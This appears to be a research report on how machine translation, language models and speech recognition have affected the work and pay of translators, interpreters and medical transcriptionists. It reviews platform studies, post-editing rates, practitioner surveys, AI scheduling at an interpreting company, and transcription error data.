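Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, used a similar method to study ChatGPT. They collected the complete work histories of 7,181 translators and 6,293 construction designers on a freelance platform that operates in more than 180 countries. They chose construction design as the comparison because ChatGPT could do little of it. They paired translators with designers who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs, which left 2,276 workers in total.

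Their data run from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around ChatGPT's release. The equation is:

log(Y) = β × ChatGPT + γ × tenure + worker effect + month effect + error

Y is either the number of jobs a worker accepted in a month or the worker's earnings from those jobs. The variable ChatGPT equals 1 for translators after the release and 0 otherwise. The worker effect removes lasting differences between workers, and the month effect removes monthly changes common to both groups.

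Compared with the designers, translators accepted 9.0 percent fewer translation jobs and earned 29.7 percent less from them. The two groups had followed similar trends in the six months before the release. The gap in jobs then widened from about 7 percent in January 2023 to 12 percent in October. Two alternative methods produced smaller estimates of the losses. Allowing each market its own time trend reduced them to 6 percent of jobs and 24 percent of earnings, while replacing the matched pairs with a weighted mix of comparison workers reduced them to 5 and 15 percent.

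The 29.7 percent loss in earnings that Qiao and colleagues report is less reliable than it looks, because it mainly reflects more months without any translation work and doesn't measure a 30 percent pay cut. In the full sample of translators, four months in five contained no translation job. The regression includes these empty months, but zero has no logarithm, so Qiao and colleagues must have adjusted the zeros somehow. The usual way is to add one to every figure. If they did that, going from one typical job a month, worth about $275, to none counts as a drop of 5.6 on the log scale. Translation's share of the jobs a translator accepted fell by 5.7 percentage points, probably in large part because of extra empty months. Multiplying 0.057 by 5.6 gives 0.32, almost all of the 0.353 that they convert into the 29.7 percent loss. With the same adjustment, counting in cents instead of dollars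 would have produced a loss of around 45 percent from the same data.

The comparison group raises another problem, which becomes visible in the results for other kinds of freelancer. These are some of the 13 markets that Qiao and colleagues measured against construction design:

| Market | Jobs accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and localisation | −9% | −30% |
| Professional and business writing | −8% | −32% |
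| Language tutoring and interpreting | −7% | −15% (could be chance) |
| Web development | +6% | +67% |
| Corporate and contract law | +13% | +67% |
| Marketing and brand strategy | +21% | +249% |
| Photography | +24% | +177% |

Qiao and colleagues read the gains as evidence that ChatGPT made these workers more productive. That is believable for web developers, but ChatGPT surely did not nearly triple photographers' earnings. Some of the huge percentages must come from how the study handled zeros. But photographers also accepted more jobs, as did workers in nine other markets, which suggests that construction designers were having a bad year, possibly because of rising interest rates. If they were, the study understates translators' losses. Measured against photographers instead of construction designers, translators would have lost roughly a quarter of their jobs, though the two estimates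 come from different matched samples.

The fall in the row for tutoring and interpreting is weak evidence about interpreters. People can practise a language with ChatGPT instead of hiring a tutor, so the fall may have come entirely from tutoring.

To explain why one tool could help web developers and hurt translators, Qiao and colleagues built a model of n freelancers who sell the same service. Let a be the share of the tasks in a job that AI can do. A freelancer's cost of doing the job is (1 − a)c, so better AI saves her effort. But better AI also persuades some clients to do without her, so the size of the market, S(a), shrinks as a rises. If the price falls by b for each extra job on offer, each freelancer in the model ends up doing this many jobs:

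q = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] / [b(n + 1)]

An improvement in AI raises q as long as the saving in cost, c, outweighs the loss of clients. Past some level of a, which the researchers call the inflection point, the loss is larger and every further improvement lowers q. They assume that clients leave faster and faster as AI improves, so an occupation that passes the point does not return to the earlier phase. They estimate that translation had already passed it when ChatGPT came out. GPT-4, released in March 2023, made things slightly worse for translators.

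The model describes the choice well, but the data are only a weak test of it. Three of the 13 markets showed losses after the first release, and Qiao and colleagues could follow them for only a few months after the second. In the model, AI can only shrink the market for human work. But if cheap machine drafts led more companies to expand abroad and order careful translations of their contracts, S(a) could rise.

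Other studies of freelancers also found falling demand. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Teutloff and co-authors (2025) found significant falls in demand for writing and translation after ChatGPT, with the sharpest falls in short jobs. It also reports that Demirci and co-authors (2025) found a 21 percent drop in postings, but that figure is for writing and coding. *AI and jobs* describes research in which writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both declined in number, but jobs fell faster, so the freelancers who stayed faced more competition. Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave than less experienced ones, perhaps because they had better options elsewhere.

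### Was it AI or a weak economy?

The Financial Times' June 2026 newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports a much larger figure. New translation projects advertised on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute developed. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general drop in freelance hiring after the pandemic. It also counts new projects across several marketplaces, while Qiao and colleagues counted the jobs that existing freelancers accepted on one platform over a shorter period. The two figures don't contradict each other, but only Qiao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI.

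*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of recent research, reports that some economists attribute falling demand for AI-exposed work to a contracting economy. It also cites Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), who used a difference-in-differences design in Denmark and concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among young workers. Because their result covers early-career workers in general, an occupation as small as translation could lose much of its work without visibly changing the result.

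Translation and business writing declined while law, marketing and project management held up on the same platform in the same months, and short jobs declined most. One would expect this pattern if clients were trying ChatGPT on small jobs first. A weak economy could conceivably have produced it too, but is a poor explanation on its own for the decline in translation.

More recent data show a similar pattern for writing. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients advertise on Upwork, a large freelance platform. People used ChatGPT heavily for content writing, and freelance postings for that work fell sharply. This is only a correlation, and it concerns writing rather than translation, but the two fields had followed similar trends in 2023.

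### How much of the trade do the platforms cover?

Freelance platforms are a marginal part of the translation business. The translators in Qiao and colleagues' full sample accepted an average of 0.43 translation jobs a month and earned $112 from them. Almost nobody could live on that, so most must have had other income, and the study can't show whether that income rose or fell. A translator who left the platform for steady agency work would look the same in the data as one who left the profession.

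The Online Labour Index is broader but has the same limitation. *Online Labour Index 2020* (2021) lists the platforms the index tracks: five in English, including Upwork and Fiverr, three in Spanish and three in Russian. The index leaves out work that agencies send directly to their own freelancers, work done by staff translators, and work that freelancers do for their own clients.

Machine translation has probably affected freelance platforms more than the translation trade as a whole. Platform jobs tend to be short and simple, and clients can stop posting them without breaking a contract. A pharmaceutical company that has an approved supplier and must satisfy a regulator can't switch to ChatGPT as quickly. Platforms are therefore useful as an early sign of which work is vulnerable, but applying their percentages to all translators would be wrong.

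The platform's job counts could understate the damage. If a client who used to pay for a full translation now pays much less for someone to correct a machine's draft, the platform still records one job.

### Does cheaper translation create more work?

When the price of something falls, people usually buy more of it. If machine translation led clients to order enough extra translation, and people still had to work on it, translators could have at least as much work as before.

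eBay provides the best evidence that cheap translation stimulates business. The company introduced its own machine translation system for several language pairs, most notably English and Spanish. Because it did so at distinct moments, the change can serve as a natural experiment, and exports on eBay rose by more than a tenth as a result. Language had evidently been stopping people from buying things they wanted.

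The additional sales probably didn't create much work for translators. No seller would have paid a professional to translate a listing for a used camera lens into Spanish, so the software didn't take that job from anyone. Some small exporters might eventually grow large enough to need translated contracts or safety documents. Frey expects better translation to help businesses in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka bid for work abroad, which would benefit them greatly even if translators gained nothing.

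Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported in 2023 that translation combining machine and human work cost about 40 percent less, and that customers had more documents translated as a result. With a 40 percent price cut, volume has to rise by two-thirds to keep total spending the same. The total hours of human work also depend on how much time translators still spend on each document.

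Frey's revenue figures suggest that spending on translation did not rise much. He puts the American translation industry at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, and calls this an expansion. Revenue grew by about 10 percent over those nine years, but consumer prices rose by 18 percent, so revenue fell by about 6 percent after inflation. If translation prices were also falling, clients were getting more text for their money without spending more on it.

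The most optimistic evidence on jobs comes from *Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023), a study for the OECD. It used online job vacancies from 10 countries to track demand for language professionals between 2015 and 2019, a period that includes Google's switch to neural translation. The OECD later said that advances in machine translation had not replaced the work of language professionals in this period. The vacancies came from Lightcast, a labour market data company, which said in a press release, *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), that translation apps had not cut the number of postings. Its economist Layla O'Kane said that translators were using AI "to get more done".

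If translators were getting more done while employers advertised as many jobs as before, demand for translation must have been growing, which supports the idea that cheaper translation creates work. But vacancies are a loose guide to employment, because employers also advertise to replace people who leave. Vacancy counts also omit most freelance work, where clients can cut back without withdrawing an advert. And the study has no comparison group like the areas with little Google Translate use, so it can't show how many vacancies there would have been without the software.

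For that reason the OECD's finding is compatible with Llanos-Paredes and Frey's. Vacancies held steady while trade and migration expanded, but they could easily have grown without machine translation. The OECD data also end three years before ChatGPT's release, when the software was worse and clients had less reason to trust it. Lightcast published its reassuring press release in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when translators in Qiao and colleagues' data were already losing jobs.

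## What has happened to the work and pay of translators and interpreters who remain?

Translators who still have work spend more of their time correcting machine drafts, usually at a lower rate per word. Some earn as much per hour as before and others much less, depending on how much time the draft saves. In surveys, many say they are unhappy with their income, although most still like the job. The surveys also show that few of them are young. Interpreters face less direct competition from machines, but some at a large American company have lost paid hours and work more intensely in the hours they have left.

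### How agencies pay for post-editing

An agency can pay for post-editing by the hour or by the word. If it pays by the hour, a bad machine draft costs the agency money because the translator takes longer to fix it. If it pays by the word, the translator does the extra work unpaid, though she also benefits when a good draft saves her time. Agencies usually set the per-word rate at a discount to their rate for translating from scratch.

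Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, asked freelance translators in Belgium how agencies paid them for post-editing. They mentioned rates per word of the original text 63 times and hourly rates nine times, but 59 of the 81 who gave an opinion thought hourly pay suited the work best. The average agency rate per word was about 40 percent lower for post-editing than for translation. From English to French, for example, it was about 5 cents instead of 9. Most agencies also paid less for sentences that matched a translation memory, and some translators had to check certain passages for free.

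Hourly pay would not necessarily solve the problem. The few hourly agency rates that Girletti and Lefer collected for English to French averaged about €32 for translation and €25 for post-editing. Only four translators reported the first rate and two the second, far too few to rely on, but agencies can evidently pay less for post-editing by the hour as well as by the word.

Some language service companies base pay on edit distance, the smallest number of character changes that would turn the machine's draft into the final version. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) found that edit distance does not correlate strongly with working speed. Edit distance does not include the time spent finding a mistake, so changing "milligrams" to "micrograms" counts as three letters however long the translator took to notice the error.

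### When a lower rate cuts hourly pay

Suppose a translator charges €0.10 a word and translates 500 words an hour, so she earns €50 an hour. Her agency then switches the work to post-editing machine drafts and offers €0.06 a word. She has to edit 833 words an hour to earn the same €50. If she can edit only 650, she earns €39.

More generally, let d be the discount and s the share of her time that the draft saves. Then:

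new hourly earnings = old hourly earnings × (1 − d) / (1 − s)

A translator's hourly earnings stay the same when the percentage discount on her rate equals the percentage of her time that the draft saves. With a 40 percent discount, she earns no less per hour only if the draft saves at least 40 percent of her time.

Terribile's data suggest that the average post-editor just about manages this. She analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists handled for TranslateMedia, a language service company, between January 2019 and June 2021. Post-editors processed 66 percent more words per hour than people translating from scratch, which means 40 percent less time per word. At that speed, the translator in the example would process 830 words an hour instead of 500 and earn €49.80, about the same as before. The agency and its clients would keep the whole saving.

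But the average is a poor guide to any particular translator. Post-editing raised speed by 130 percent from French to English, which would bring her hourly earnings to €69, but lowered it by 7 percent from English to Swedish, which would leave her with €28. Post-editing from English to Polish looked faster on average only because of a few very fast jobs, at least one of which was too fast to be real. It was slower than translating from scratch in the other 89 percent of jobs.

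TranslateMedia's figures probably overstate how well post-editing pays compared with translation. The company's software did not count pauses longer than two minutes, so it missed much of the time translators spent on research. If every 1,000 words needed an extra half-hour of research, with or without a machine draft, a translator would earn €40 an hour from translation and €35 from post-editing, a cut of 12 percent. The company also tended to choose well-structured, repetitive texts for post-editing, so some of the extra speed may have come from easier material.

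A translator who uses machine translation without telling the client can charge her normal rate and keep the saving. At 830 words an hour, she would earn €83 an hour. In Girletti and Lefer's survey, 60 percent said they never did this and 12 percent said they did it often or systematically, so translators use the software more than their invoices show. Some who answered "never" added that they used machine output for inspiration or to speed up a draft, which they didn't regard as post-editing.

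### A randomised experiment with language models

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, avoided the problem of easier texts by assigning tools to translators at random. He recruited 300 professionals through the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr to translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, then five more with either one of 13 language models or no AI. The texts included business, academic and literary writing, and each took about ten minutes to translate. Three experienced translators graded every translation on a seven-point scale. Participants received $10 for completing all six texts, plus $2 for each translation graded six or higher.

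Translators with a language model took 31 percent less time than those without one. Their average grade was 4.71, compared with 4.51, a difference that could be due to chance. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3 percent faster, their grades rose by a quarter of a point, and they earned 16.1 percent more per minute.

Most of that increase in earnings comes from how Merali paid the translators. With a fixed fee, taking 12.3 percent less time raises earnings per minute by 14 percent even if the translation is no better. In the real market, fees fall too. If Merali had paid 40 percent less for AI-assisted texts, as Belgian agencies do for post-editing, translators using AI would have earned about 13 percent less per minute than those working unaided.

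The half of the translators who were slower on their first text gained more. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut their time by 21.1 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for the faster half. Merali calls the two groups low-skilled and high-skilled, but a slow translator may just be careful. Either way, faster translators used to earn more per hour at the same rate per word, and language models seem to reduce that advantage.

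The largest model in the experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so savings would probably be bigger in a repeat with newer models. But Merali's comparison group had no translation software, while many working translators were already post-editing neural machine translation by 2024. The 31 percent saving is therefore relative to translating without software, not to using the tools many translators already had.

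### Novels, legal documents and routine text

Literary translators used to have good reason to dismiss machine-translated drafts. In a 2018 experiment that Terribile cites, working from drafts produced by neural machine translation raised translators' speed from 503 to 685 words an hour, which was not enough to make up for a 40 percent discount on their rates.

A newer trial had a more favourable result. In *Extending CREAMT* (2025), Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues asked four literary translators to put passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian. Translating from scratch took them 116 minutes in total, correcting drafts by GPT-4 took 64, and correcting drafts by the older, weaker GPT-3.5 took 120.

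Castaldo and colleagues also scored creativity. They counted how often the translators found inventive solutions in places that called for them, then multiplied that share by an automatic quality score. The corrected GPT-4 version scored 26.5 percent and the translation from scratch 25.5 percent, which is practically the same. This evidence is limited to four translators and one novel, and an automatic score is a questionable measure of how well Atwood has been translated. The time saving is large enough to take seriously, but the measured time excludes any reading the translators did before they began.

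Post-editing also saves time on legal texts. In *Machine translation for language access in government settings*, 27 professional translators worked on government legal documents from English into Spanish, and post-editing was significantly faster than translating from scratch, with similar quality. If legal translators are better protected than others, it is probably because mistakes in their texts are expensive and clients want a person to take responsibility for them. Law was the most common specialism in Girletti and Lefer's survey, but they report rates by language pair rather than by field, so their figures don't show whether rates for legal work have fallen.

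Routine technical and marketing texts probably have the least protection. They made up almost all of TranslateMedia's post-editing, and they often contain repeated sentences, so the discounts add up. Suppose 30 percent of a manual matches earlier translations exactly. If an agency pays nothing for those sentences and €0.06 a word for the rest, the translator earns €42 for 1,000 words instead of €100. She may still have to read the sentences she isn't paid for.

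The table applies the typical 40 percent discount to the speeds that Terribile, Merali, and Castaldo and colleagues report.

| Text | Change in words per hour | Change in hourly earnings at a 40% lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly marketing texts, 11 language pairs | +66% | None |
| Mostly marketing texts, French to English | +130% | +38% |
| Mostly marketing texts, English to Swedish | −7% | −44% |
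| Short mixed texts, average of 13 language models | +45% | −13% |
| Novel, neural draft (2018) | +36% | −18% |
| Novel, GPT-3.5 draft | −3% | −42% |
| Novel, GPT-4 draft | +80% | +8% |

Drafts have improved since most of these tests, so translators may now save more time. But if agencies pay lower rates whenever the drafts improve, translators have to keep getting faster to earn the same.

Besides improving the drafts, the main way to speed up the work is to highlight words that may be wrong, which has had mixed results. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 42 professional post-editors drafts with such highlights. How well this worked depended on the kind of text, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people differed only modestly from automatic ones, so more accurate error detection might not help much.

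### What translators say about their income and plans

Girletti and Lefer's survey received 176 valid responses between June and August 2024. Of those who rated their overall income, 38 percent were satisfied with it and 49 percent were dissatisfied. Two-thirds were satisfied with their pay for translating for direct clients, but only a third with their pay for translating for agencies and a fifth with their pay for post-editing for agencies. Even so, 64 percent were satisfied with the job as a whole.

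The rates respondents reported are better evidence than their satisfaction, because resentment is less likely to distort them. Agencies paid about €0.10 a word for translation, the same as in a 2018 survey. Belgian consumer prices have risen by about 23 percent since then, so that rate now buys almost a fifth less. Direct clients' rates fell from €0.13 to €0.12. Software is a likely cause, but respondents also complained about freelancers who undercut them.

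Girletti and Lefer recruited respondents through the Belgian translators' association and social media, so the response rate is unknown. Translators unhappy with their pay had more reason to complete a long questionnaire about it, which could make the results too negative. But the survey was for working freelancers, so it missed those who had already quit, which could have the opposite effect.

For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association to take a survey in November and December 2025. The response rate was low. Members started the survey 499 times, equivalent to 18 percent of the membership, and 175 people (6 percent) finished it. When asked whether AI had made them consider leaving the profession, 29.4 percent said yes, 17.8 percent were undecided and 52.8 percent said no.

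The 29.4 percent who are thinking of leaving amount to 58 people, about 2 percent of the association's members. The true share is presumably well above 2 percent, since some of those who didn't answer must also be thinking of leaving. But it could easily be below 29 percent, because a 45-minute questionnaire about AI appeals most to translators who feel strongly about the subject or have spare time because they have lost work.

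But the survey could also understate the damage. If AI had already driven out 20 of every 100 translators, and 24 of the remaining 80 were thinking of leaving, a survey of those 80 would put the share thinking of leaving at 30 percent, even though 44 of the original 100 had left or were considering it.

British translators seemed more settled a year earlier. In *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life*, Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a professional body. The survey drew 381 responses in August and September 2024, according to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026). The abstract, *Translators work related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025), describes the translators' quality of working life as moderately high, and higher than that of British academics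 in most aspects. The translators were less positive about their control over their work and the sustainability of their careers.

Bowker and Rodrigues note that two-thirds of the British respondents agreed that they would stay in the profession for at least five years. This doesn't prove that morale is worse in Quebec or has fallen since 2024, because the British question also covers people who plan to retire, while the Quebec question was specifically about AI. The British respondents may also be better off than the trade as a whole, because struggling translators are more likely to let their membership lapse.

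Post-editing made up an average of 23.5 percent of the British translators' work. Those who did more of it felt less fairly paid and less suited to their jobs. Post-editing may be making them unhappy, but translators who can't find better work may also be more likely to accept it.

Mao and Zheng (2026), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, analyzed 268 survey responses from spring 2025, mostly from translators working between English and Chinese. Translators who relied heavily on generative AI tended to have a weaker professional identity, particularly when they used it for tasks that require expertise. The measure of identity covered job satisfaction, recognition and social status. Mao and Zheng excluded people who did not use generative AI, so the results don't cover translators who dislike it too much to try it.

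By 2024, 36 percent of translators surveyed by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, said generative AI had already cost them work, and 43 percent said it had reduced their income, according to TNW's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). If the same people answered both questions, at least 7 percent had lost income without losing work, presumably because clients were paying less. The union was campaigning for AI developers to pay its members, which gave respondents a reason to emphasise their losses.

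The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) covers a wider area. The 2026 edition was open to freelancers, companies, students and teachers, according to the European Commission's *Final week to contribute to the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026* (2025). Bowker and Rodrigues write that translators reported falling volumes of work in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, although business in entertainment and culture picked up. Because the survey is open, it has no meaningful response rate. Different people may also answer each year, so the results can change even if the industry doesn't.

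### Who is still entering the profession?

Nearly half of the respondents in Quebec had more than 20 years of experience, and only four had two years or less. In Belgium, 10 percent were under 30 and 35 percent were 50 or older. Elia (2025), a European association of language companies, said that people under 30 remained significantly underrepresented despite efforts to reach young professionals.

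Surveys of this kind probably exaggerate the shortage of young translators, because beginners are less likely to belong to a professional association. In Quebec, 92 percent of respondents were certified translators. Still, an ageing workforce would fit Llanos-Paredes and Frey's estimates, which suggest that machine translation mainly prevented new jobs from appearing.

Bowker and Rodrigues report that fewer students are enrolling in translation programmes in Canada. They cite a news report from May 2023, only six months after ChatGPT's release, so the decline must have begun for other reasons, possibly including neural machine translation. The federal Translation Bureau, the main employer of Canadian translators, now plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030, which will not have helped recruitment.

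Students who do enrol may struggle to find a work placement, which a degree must include to count towards certification in Quebec. Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators how AI had affected their willingness to supervise students. Only 48 were in a position to do so, but 23 of them had become less willing, including 13 who were no longer willing at all. Another 18 felt the same and 7 were more willing. The 2025 and 2026 ELIS results hint at a similar reluctance in Europe, though this may have more to do with the industry's downturn than with AI.

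Trainee translators used to learn on simple, general texts, many of which software now translates. A beginner may at first produce worse work than the machine, so an employer who trains her is paying for skills that will be useful only later, and she might then take them to another employer. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest making more use of public subsidies, such as a Canadian programme that pays up to half the cost of a young person's placement at a company.

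Merali's results are somewhat encouraging for beginners, since the slowest translators gained the most from AI. But post-editors also need to recognise mistakes in text that reads fluently, which is a different skill from working faster, and they still need somewhere to learn it.

### Interpreters at LanguageLine

The American company LanguageLine Solutions provides interpreters by phone and video to hospitals, courts and government agencies. In 2025 it introduced NiCE, a program that uses AI to forecast demand and schedule staff. The program has changed interpreters' working lives, though it doesn't do any interpreting itself.

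Thompson interviewed half a dozen LanguageLine employees for *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (September 2026), and they described heavier workloads and erratic schedules. Sara Ramirez, a Spanish interpreter, said that whole shifts disappeared at short notice and that the time of her break changed seemingly at random. In busy hours she had as little as 15 seconds between calls, down from a few minutes. The Communications Workers of America, which is trying to unionise the interpreters, surveyed 161 workers, and most reported high levels of burnout and too little time between calls.

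In May, Huo (2026) had reported similar complaints for the American broadcaster NPR in *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay*. Tax forms showed that Yves Valerus, a Haitian Creole interpreter, earned 18 percent less from LanguageLine in 2025 than in 2024. One part-time worker's pay fell by more than 70 percent. The company put interpreters on unpaid "mandatory involuntary time off", sometimes in the middle of a working day, while its code of conduct barred them from working for other translation services.

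Tighter scheduling may explain why interpreters had both fewer hours and more work. Suppose each call lasts ten minutes and the gap between calls shrinks from two minutes to 15 seconds. An interpreter then spends about 58 minutes of every hour on calls instead of 50, and the company can handle the same number of calls with 15 percent fewer paid hours.

Their hourly pay was already low. Interpreters who responded to a union survey earned an average of $20.19 an hour, according to CWA's *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out*. The national median for interpreters and translators in 2025 works out at about $29.

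LanguageLine told NPR that it had adjusted schedules because demand was lower than expected, and blamed industry-wide difficulties, including the Trump administration's policies. It acknowledged that schedules had been unusually unpredictable and said it was changing its system to make them more stable. In response to complaints that the work was exhausting, it said it "absolutely and categorically" did not want this for its interpreters. It is testing AI interpreting for "routine, repetitive tasks", but says that its interpreters rarely do these now and that it does not aim to cut jobs.

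These accounts come largely from a union campaign, so they may not be typical of the company's interpreters. Lower demand plausibly explains the lost hours, but not the shorter gaps between calls. With fewer calls and the same staffing, interpreters would have had longer gaps. If the gaps did shrink, LanguageLine must have cut working hours by more than demand fell, or matched them much more closely to demand.

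## Why did medical transcription shrink, and who took over the work?

Medical transcription shrank because speech recognition made each transcriptionist faster, employers sent dictation abroad, and clinicians began to produce more of their own notes. Transcriptionists' greater speed probably can't explain the lost jobs by itself. Clinicians took over a large part of the work, and many then paid scribes to do it.

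### From the hospital to the home office

Transcription began as one of a medical secretary's duties, and some secretaries took shorthand in the room while the doctor worked. It became a separate occupation in the 1970s. Hospitals could send tapes to typists at home, but only to those who lived within a reasonable distance. Digital recordings and fast home internet connections removed that limit, so a hospital could hand its dictation to a transcription company whose typists could live anywhere.

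The *2007 Medical Transcription Survey* (David, 2007) collected responses from 3,809 transcriptionists, nine in ten of them working in the United States. Nearly all were women, and by then 72 percent worked mainly from home. About 54 percent worked for transcription companies and 39 percent directly for a hospital or other healthcare provider. Members of the main professional association made up 39 percent of the sample, surely more than their share of the trade, so the survey may have missed people less attached to the job.

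A transcriptionist who types for the same doctors for years learns how they speak, and so works faster and more accurately. Outsourcing made this familiarity harder to gain, and the contract price did not reflect the loss. In David's survey, 59 percent of respondents typed for several doctors at several hospitals or practices, and some had to learn more than a thousand voices.

Recordings could be sent to India or the Philippines, where labour was cheaper, as well as to home workers in places like Ohio. David thought most American dictation was still transcribed in the country in 2007, though he admitted that his survey reached workers abroad poorly. But foreign competition could lower American pay before much of the work had moved, because a hospital could use a cheap foreign quote to bargain with its American contractor.

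### What happened to pay per line

Many hospitals paid transcriptionists by the hour, while transcription companies mostly paid by the line. Paying by the line shifted risk to the workers, who earned nothing when the recordings ran out or the computer crashed, and less per hour when a doctor mumbled.

Outsourcing could cut a transcriptionist's pay sharply. *Life on the Low End of the Pay Scale* (Schaeffer, 2015) describes a transcriptionist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center who earned $16.58 an hour until the hospital outsourced the work in 2013. The contractor paid eight cents a line, and her pay for two weeks fell from $1,012 to $330. At that rate, $330 represents roughly 4,000 lines, about a third of what transcription companies usually expected of a full-time worker. She may have been slow on an unfamiliar system, or the contractor may have had too little work for her.

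Back-end speech recognition then turned typing into editing, and employers typically cut the rate per line by a third to a half, expecting output to rise enough to make up for it. AHDI's *Technological Impact on Compensation* (2015), a guide from the transcriptionists' professional association, notes that many technology companies advertised up to triple the usual output. According to AHDI, some experienced transcriptionists did double their output, but this could take months or years and not everyone managed it. It advised employers to measure the gain before changing the rate.

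In *MTs Seek a Fair Shake* (Eramo, 2012), the transcription manager at a large Florida hospital system said that output rose by only 25 percent. The system paid the same incentive for typed and edited lines. If it had halved the rate, a worker paid purely by the line would have earned 37.5 percent less per hour.

*Let's Do the Math* (Kivi, 2018) gives typical rates and speeds for transcription companies. Kivi worked for a company that used only American labour, so he had a commercial reason to criticise its rivals, but his figures are specific enough to check.

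| Work | Cents per line | Lines per hour | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 8 | 150 | $12.00 |
| Editing, at the speeds in companies' reports | 4 | 250–350 | $10.00–14.00 |
| Editing, including time to open and close files | 4 | 200–240 | $8.00–9.60 |
| The same, after one company cut its rate in 2018 | 3 | 200–240 | $6.00–7.20 |

Kivi says that true speeds are about 80 percent of those in the companies' reports, which would allow up to 280 lines an hour rather than 240. At four cents a line, that is $11.20 an hour, still less than the pay for typing. The pay in the final row is below the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and employers have to make up the difference. Thirteen transcriptionists sued Transcend Services in 2012, alleging that it paid them only for time with their hands on the keyboard and that their pay therefore fell below the minimum.

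The fastest typists had the most to lose from software that did the typing. It might double a slow typist's output, but a very fast typist could not double hers because she could not listen to dictation at twice the speed. Merali similarly found that language models helped slower translators most.

Managers quoted in the trade press may have exaggerated the overall fall in pay. The head of one transcription company told Schaeffer that average salaries had dropped from $55,000 to about $35,000 in ten years. But David notes that the official average was only $32,120 in 2007. The $55,000 figure may describe experienced people at good employers, who probably did take large pay cuts.

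### How much did the transcriptionist's editing matter?

Transcriptionists told researchers that correcting a draft was a different skill from typing one. The editor has to listen to the doctor's words while reading a draft that may not match them, and small words are easy to skip. Some experienced transcriptionists worried that newcomers would trust the software over their own judgement.

In *Listening To What is Said* (2009), David, Garcia, Rawls and Chand used observations of transcription work to examine the knowledge it requires. They recommended using speech recognition to support transcriptionists and advised against total automation. In David's survey, about four in five respondents said that clinicians had dictated a wrong drug or dose in at least some of the recordings they handled. Speech recognition would reproduce these mistakes even if it transcribed every word correctly, which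 helps explain the advice against total automation. The survey recorded transcriptionists' impressions rather than a count of errors, and half of the respondents rarely or never learned how their queries were resolved.

Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, measured the effect of editing. They followed 217 notes from 2016 through a back-end system at two American health organisations and compared each version with a careful transcript of the original recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or a lawsuit.

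| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software draft | 7.4 | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 15% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 8% |

One draft changed "there is distal biliary obstruction" to "there is no distal biliary obstruction". Another replaced Rapamune, a transplant drug, with the heart drug verapamil. Clinically significant errors fell from 468 in the drafts to 41 after transcriptionists edited them, then to 21 in the signed notes.

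The results may make the transcriptionists look slightly more accurate than they were, because the people who prepared the reference transcripts consulted the transcriptionists' versions and could have repeated their mistakes. But only a large number of such mistakes would change the conclusion. The results are also for software from 2016, before large language models.

Physicians evidently corrected some errors, but not always carefully. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists had left where they could not understand the recording, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. With a front-end system, which radiology departments had already tried, the same physicians would have had to find most of the errors themselves. Zhou and colleagues' data can't show whether they would have read more carefully if nobody else had checked the draft.

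### Radiologists as their own typists

Radiologists have used speech recognition since 1981, according to *The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports*. The earliest systems made them pause between words, and software that could follow continuous speech arrived in 1994. By 2000 medical centres were moving the work of correcting reports from typists to radiologists. One section of Elsberry's article on the change, *Vocal Discord* (2000), is headed "Unpaid labor".

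AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported an early comparison of speech recognition with a transcription service. Of 125 reports produced with speech recognition, 94 percent contained at least one error, compared with 14 percent of 153 reports from the transcription service. Reports were approved faster with speech recognition, in an average of 26 hours instead of 36. The software cost $789,599 to introduce, and the transcription service cost $475,059 a year, so the researchers calculated that the software would pay for itself in a year and eight months.

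Dividing the first cost by the second gives exactly that result. The calculation seems to leave out any continued spending on transcription, the cost of running the software, and the value of the radiologists' extra time.

A private radiology practice that did count its radiologists' time came to the opposite conclusion in a comparison published in 2008. Dictating a report with speech recognition took 50 percent longer than dictating it for a transcriptionist, even though the reports were 24 percent shorter, so the radiologists spent about twice as long per word. Before sign-off, nine in ten speech recognition reports contained errors, compared with one in ten transcribed reports, and 35 percent of the speech recognition reports still contained errors after sign-off. At average salaries, the extra time cost $6.10 per case, or $76,250 a year.

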